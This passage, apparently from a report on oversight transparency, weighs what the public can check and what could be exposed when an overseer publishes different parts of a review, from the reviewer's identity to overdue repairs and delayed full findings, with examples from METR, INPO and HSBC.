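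### What the public could see

The choice is therefore wider than full publication or complete secrecy. The table compares seven things that an organisation or overseer could publish.

| What the public sees | What it can check | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| That a review took place | Whether a promised review happened | A suspected problem, if the organisation is reviewed only when something goes wrong |
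| The mandate | Whether the reviewer could examine the main dangers | Which systems the overseer is worried about |
| The reviewer's name and funding | Competence, other business with the organisation and dependence on its fees | The reviewer to hackers or pressure |
| A headline verdict | Whether the organisation's public claims agree with the reviewer's conclusion | A bank to a run, or a poorly guarded site to attack |
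| A redaction statement | Whether the reviewer thinks the missing material would change the conclusions | Little, though it may reveal that something serious is missing |
| The number of overdue repairs | Whether the organisation and the overseer act on findings | Continuing weaknesses, if there are few sites or the descriptions are too specific |
| The full findings after a delay | Whether earlier summaries were fair and the overseer responded properly | Sources, and faults that other organisations still have |

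The first three should normally be public. They reveal little about an organisation's weaknesses, and disclosing the reviewer's name gives staff little reason to hide faults. They also allow people to reject a review that could never have worked, such as a two-day visit by a business partner, although they are not enough to show that a review was effective.

A headline verdict is more informative but riskier. A verdict of "unsafe" could start a run on a bank before its managers can act. The reviewer may also come under pressure to soften the verdict, because everybody will read it. A redaction statement is less risky, but readers have to trust the reviewer's judgement about what matters, as METR's readers had to.

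Publishing the number of overdue repairs gives the public the best check on an overseer that fails to act. The laboratory could announce that reviewers had found 12 serious faults and that managers had missed the deadline for repairing three of them by more than six months. Neighbours would not know which doors leaked, but they could ask their regulator why it had not acted. The overseer could make the figures look better by extending deadlines or accepting a memo as a repair, as INPO did at the Hatch plant. The laboratory should therefore measure delays from the original deadlines, and the reviewer should confirm each repair.

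Delayed release can reveal whether all these summaries were honest. In the HSBC case, the judge thought that the risk to customers' confidence had faded after a decade, but that foreign regulators still expected secrecy. Future mandates could prevent that expectation by stating at the start that the report will become public after, say, ten years, except for the names of people who might face retaliation. Some regulators might refuse to cooperate on those terms. Publication would also come too late to protect anyone from the original faults, but an overseer who ignored the report would know that people could eventually find out.
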